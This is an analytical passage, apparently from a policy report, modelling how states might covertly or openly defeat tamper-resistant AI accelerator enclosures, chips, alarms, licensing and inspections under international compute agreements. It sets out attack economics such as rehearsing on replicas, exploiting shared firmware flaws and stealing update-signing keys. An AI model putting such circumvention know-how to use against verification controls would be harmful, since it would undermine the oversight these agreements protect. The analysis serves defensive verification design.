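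When half the attempts on a rack fail, destroyed accelerators account for $40,000 of the $54,000 cost per freed accelerator. The cost therefore depends more on how reliably a failed attempt destroys the accelerators than on how expensive the wall is to breach. If failed attempts left the accelerators intact and the state could try again on the same rack, each freed accelerator would cost only $14,000. If the mechanism destroyed only three quarters of the accelerators in a failed attempt, leaving 18 working, the cost would be about $35,000.

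Destruction is a stronger deterrent to a state that cannot buy replacements. If export controls or a treaty made each accelerator worth $100,000 to the state, freeing one through a rack attack that succeeds 50 percent of the time would cost $114,000. Attacking chips one by one would cost $33,000 each.

Practice can raise the success rate. A state that wrecked 20 full racks while learning would lose $58 million worth of accelerators. That would add $8,000 to the cost of each accelerator if the state later freed 7,200, but less than $600 if it freed 100,000. It could practise for far less money on enclosures filled with dummy boards, and an open design would make the enclosures easier to copy. Practice would be less useful if each enclosure had its own secret, such as a key derived from its wall or a hidden pattern of radio reflections.

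### Cheating without setting off an alarm

For a covert violator, the price of each accelerator matters less than the chance of discovery. Suppose a state wants to free 7,200 accelerators in secret, every attempt works, and each carries a 1 percent risk of setting off an alarm. If each accelerator has its own alarm, the state has to make 7,200 attempts and should expect 72 alarms. It has practically no chance of avoiding them all. If the accelerators are in racks of 72, it needs only 100 attempts, and its chance of setting off no alarm is

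0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37

The comparison favours small enclosures, but it assumes that every accelerator has a working alarm. Current accelerators have no sensors to alert a distant Verifier that someone has opened the package. A Prover could power off an accelerator and take it to a laboratory, and the Verifier's only clue might be a gap in the accelerator's reports. The figure of 7,200 attempts therefore applies to flexHEG's basic design, which has sensors around each accelerator, and not to chips sold today.

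The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. In practice the state would use the same method each time, and that method may or may not evade the alarm. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that it never sets off the alarm and a 50 percent chance that it does so in 2 percent of attempts. The average risk per attempt is still 1 percent, but the state now has a 50 percent chance of making all 7,200 attempts without an alarm. For 100 racks the chance is 57 percent, so most of the advantage of having thousands of separate alarms is gone.

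A state can learn which case it is in by rehearsing. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, MIRI's working draft, warns that a state could secretly test attacks on replicas and use only those that proved reliable. To have a 95 percent chance of opening 100 racks without an alarm, the state needs a method with a risk of at most about 0.05 percent per attempt. If it relied on trials alone, showing this with 95 percent confidence would take almost 6,000 consecutive alarm-free rehearsals. For 7,200 separate enclosures, it would take more than 400,000 rehearsals. A state that understood exactly how the sensors worked could manage with far fewer.

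The Verifier also has to believe that an attack on the rack caused the alarm. In a fleet of 1,400 racks with about 14 false alarms a year, one more would not stand out. According to the MIRI draft, cheating becomes safer if the Verifier accepts every anomaly as a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the Verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. The draft proposes that both sides settle in advance how an investigation will escalate until it finds either a fault or an attack, but it does not work out the procedure.

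Inspections can reveal attacks that set off no alarm. If the state has forced 100 of its 1,389 racks, inspectors who check 14 at random and always recognise a forced rack have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. If each attempt also had a 1 percent chance of setting off an alarm, and inspectors recognise every alarm caused by an attack, these inspections reduce the state's chance of escaping detection from 37 percent to about 13 percent.

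Whether that is enough depends on what the state expects to gain. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* uses a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell that cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss from being caught, is greater than the expected gain. With an 87 percent chance of detection, the loss only has to be slightly larger than the expected gain. But stealing a model's weights may take only one rack, so the chance of detection falls to about 2 percent. The loss would then have to be about 50 times the expected gain.

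Petrie and Aarne apply similar reasoning to the whole of flexHEG, which they say only has to make circumvention not worthwhile for most actors. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, saying that surprise inspections made secret violations less worthwhile. It is a poor example, because the convention has no inspection system of its own and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it.

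### Flaws that every unit shares

The models so far cover the cost of physically opening enclosures or chips, but a state could avoid that cost by exploiting a flaw in shared software. If it spent $200 million finding a flaw that let it unlock 100,000 accelerators over the network, each would cost $2,000, far less than in any of the physical attacks above. Neither a rack-sized enclosure nor a protected chip would prevent this if both depended on the flawed software.

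Manufacturers can usually correct a software flaw with an update, but the Prover may refuse to install it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that accelerators should need a new licence periodically, and that each licence should specify the oldest software version allowed. A machine with older software would stop working when its current licence ran out. With three-month licences, a state could delay an update for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but make more work for operators. Licensing cannot restore control over accelerators if the flaw already lets the state run them without a licence.

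Flaws in the hardware are harder to correct. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that manufacturers typically cannot repair them after production, and estimates that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Flaws in an enclosure could be fixed without replacing the accelerators. If researchers discover that a tool can get through a wall without triggering its sensors, inspectors could supervise the replacement of the wall or the sensors. They would have to do this before the state used the flaw, and also check the racks for earlier break-ins.

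The organisations that approve updates are another shared weakness. Someone who stole the approval key could send every machine software that removed its limits. Petrie and Aarne propose requiring several signatures. If an update needed signatures from three of five governments, a government that already held one key would have to steal two more to loosen the rules alone. It would also need two others to agree before it could fix an urgent flaw.

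Breaching one enclosure can also affect accelerators outside it. In the encryption scheme that Petrie and Aarne outline, each machine uses one key for all the data it sends and shares that key with every machine that receives the data. An attacker who breaches an enclosure therefore obtains the keys of the machines that send data to it, and could read or forge their messages. Senders could make forgery harder by occasionally signing a record of their past messages with a private key, but this would not prevent eavesdropping.

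Using several designs is one defence, as long as they fail for different reasons. MIRI's draft applies this to the computers that check the Prover's records. At least three computers, with separate suppliers, hardware and software, would have to agree before any result left the room. Designers could treat tamper sensors the same way, though how they do it matters. Suppose each type of sensor has a 10 percent chance of an undiscovered flaw, independent of the others.

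| Arrangement | Chance that a flaw exposes any racks | Chance that flaws expose every rack |
|---|---|---|
| One type of sensor on all racks | 10% | 10% |
| Three types, each on a third of the racks | 27% | 0.1% |
| All three types on every rack | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Dividing the fleet among different sensors makes a total failure very unlikely, but a partial one more likely. Putting all three types on every rack gives better protection if any one of them can raise the alarm, but produces more false alarms. These percentages are invented, and it would be difficult to make the sensors independent, because three that share a power supply or an alarm circuit could all fail together.

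Sabotage during design or manufacture could defeat even careful checks. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites researchers who hid a backdoor by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which left the circuit layout the same and made the change very hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Hiding the work from colleagues may be harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a person with experience in hardware manufacturing, who said that many people at a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip design because it requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. This is less reassuring if a government orders the change and can recruit the people who approve it.

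### Protecting both the chip and the rack

If tamper-resistant chips are placed inside a secure enclosure, an attacker has to open the rack and then defeat each accelerator separately. Petrie and Aarne recommend this layering because the enclosure makes it harder to reach the chip with tools.

The same invented figures give a rough idea of the benefit.

| Chance of opening the rack | Rack protection alone | Chip protection alone | Both |
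|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $54,000 | $27,000 | $87,000 |
| 90% | $12,000 | $27,000 | $40,000 |

With both an enclosure and tamper-resistant chips, each freed accelerator costs slightly more than the sum of the two separate costs, because the state also pays to open racks for accelerators that it later ruins. The main benefit of using both is that one still hinders the attacker if the other proves weak. If the enclosure is easy to breach, the attacker still has to pay for 72 separate attacks on chips. If the chips share a weakness that requires a probe, the attacker still has to get through the enclosure.

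On-chip protection helps only if it restricts how the chip can be used. Secure boot and a secret key don't do this if the genuine firmware allows any workload, so the chip would also need its own usage limit or a pairing with a processor inside the enclosure. Most accelerators already in data centres have neither, so the enclosure may be their only serious physical barrier.

The outer wall no longer helps once a state has openly broken the agreement and moved the accelerators to a laboratory. A state that cheats covertly, however, has to alter each accelerator and return it before anyone notices it is missing, or explain where it went. The two layers therefore reinforce each other most against a state that still wants to hide its violation. Neither layer helps against a firmware flaw that an attacker can exploit from outside the rack to bypass both the lock and the guarantee processor.

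### Guards and inspectors

Several researchers would rather make tampering visible than depend on a machine to stop it. Ansari suggests that inspectors could find traces of a state's attack by examining the hardware, cutting open sample chips or checking the registry against the accelerators on site. He reviews 20 governance mechanisms, including physical inspection, which he rates as usable now and a strong fit for a multilateral treaty. However, he notes that inspection takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously.

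*Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly proposes tamper-evident enclosures for the devices that monitor AI hardware, with routine inspections of a random sample and "ideally" tamper-proofing as well. It lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the unsolved research problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years, counting seals and video surveillance as part of the method.

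MIRI's draft relies even less on the enclosure. It assumes that complete protection against a highly capable state is unlikely in the near future and may never be possible. Cameras, sensors and perhaps guards would therefore monitor the site for as long as the system was in use, recording who entered the data centre and which machines each person touched. Inspectors would also examine samples of the equipment. Seals and physically unclonable functions (PUFs) would only add to this protection.

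This makes an attack on a rack harder even if the wall is weak. A team that needs several hours to open a rack has to explain its presence at each of 100 racks. It also has to keep the monitoring equipment producing believable records, since an unexplained gap would prompt an investigation. MIRI suggests recruiting inspectors from different backgrounds so that they watch one another, which would also reassure a Prover worried about spies.

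Seals and cameras also have weaknesses. Petrie and Aarne cite research indicating that some Cold War seals can be defeated, although they doubt that anyone could do this across a large part of a data centre without being discovered. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* groups cameras with other supplementary methods that are limited or can clearly be evaded.

People can also reveal a violation that the equipment misses. Suppose each person involved in a secret attack has a 1 percent chance of disclosing it. The chance that at least one will is 95 percent with 300 people and 18 percent with 20. These figures are again invented, and a security service would choose people who were less likely to talk, but an attack that takes many technicians is still riskier than one that takes a few programmers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that automation could reduce the number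 of people who know about large AI projects, which would make leaks less likely.

Relying on evidence and inspection can also cost less than having alarms destroy the accelerators. Over four years, guards might cost about 1 percent of the racks' price. If each alarm destroyed a rack's accelerators, one false alarm per rack per century would cost about 4 percent of the accelerators' price over the same period. A false alarm that only calls an inspector costs very little, so designers can make the sensors more sensitive and catch more real attacks.

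### After an open break with the agreement

Guards and inspectors lose most of their value when a state expels them. The other parties know at once that something is wrong, but the state has the accelerators. If the machines will run any workload, the state can ignore the Verifier and start training without opening the enclosures.

An immediate response is therefore useful only if the sealed hardware enforces a limit by itself, for example by stopping when it has no valid licence. The state then has to break in to remove the limit, and a response that destroys the accelerators during the break-in can deny it much of its fleet. A state with 100,000 accelerators and a 50 percent success rate would end up with 50,000. It may not care much about the dollar cost of the destroyed ones, since they would have been useless without a licence.

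How fast the state can free accelerators may matter more. Suppose it has 100 laboratory benches that can each attack one chip a day, with a 90 percent success rate. It frees 90 accelerators a day, and after 23 days it has as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. If the only protection is around racks, and ten teams each attack one rack a day with a 50 percent success rate, they free an average of 360 accelerators a day and reach the same number in six days. This attack would be as slow as the one on individual chips only if each rack took a team four days. These figures are also invented, but they show that an enclosure can be difficult to open and still give other states less time to react than protection on each chip would.

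The delay only helps if other states use it, for example to negotiate, impose sanctions or end their own restrictions. Delaying the first large training run by two weeks would achieve little if they needed more than a month to respond, but if they could respond within days, even an enclosure that the attacking state would eventually defeat could be worth having.

Hidden data centres are another reason to have automatic limits, because inspectors cannot find a broken seal at a site they don't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes servers that would block forbidden work wherever they were and resist attempts to remove the restriction. States would first have to make sure that factories fitted this restriction to new servers, and might also have to track down older machines.

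To prevent the theft of model weights, an enclosure needs to respond just as quickly, but it can erase keys and leave the accelerators intact. A designer could therefore let a sensitive alarm trigger key erasure and reserve destruction for much stronger evidence of a break-in.

Ansari prefers tamper evidence as the security standard but still sees a role for such controls. He rates hardware off-switches as a strong fit for treaties but says they still need research and development. He also expects states to object to giving anyone else the power to disable their machines, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot remotely switch off a nuclear plant. Petrie and colleagues have proposed requiring several governments to approve certain actions. That could work for decisions about licences, but a tamper response has to happen before anyone can vote, so the governments would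 have to agree in advance on exactly which sensor readings justify destroying a rack.
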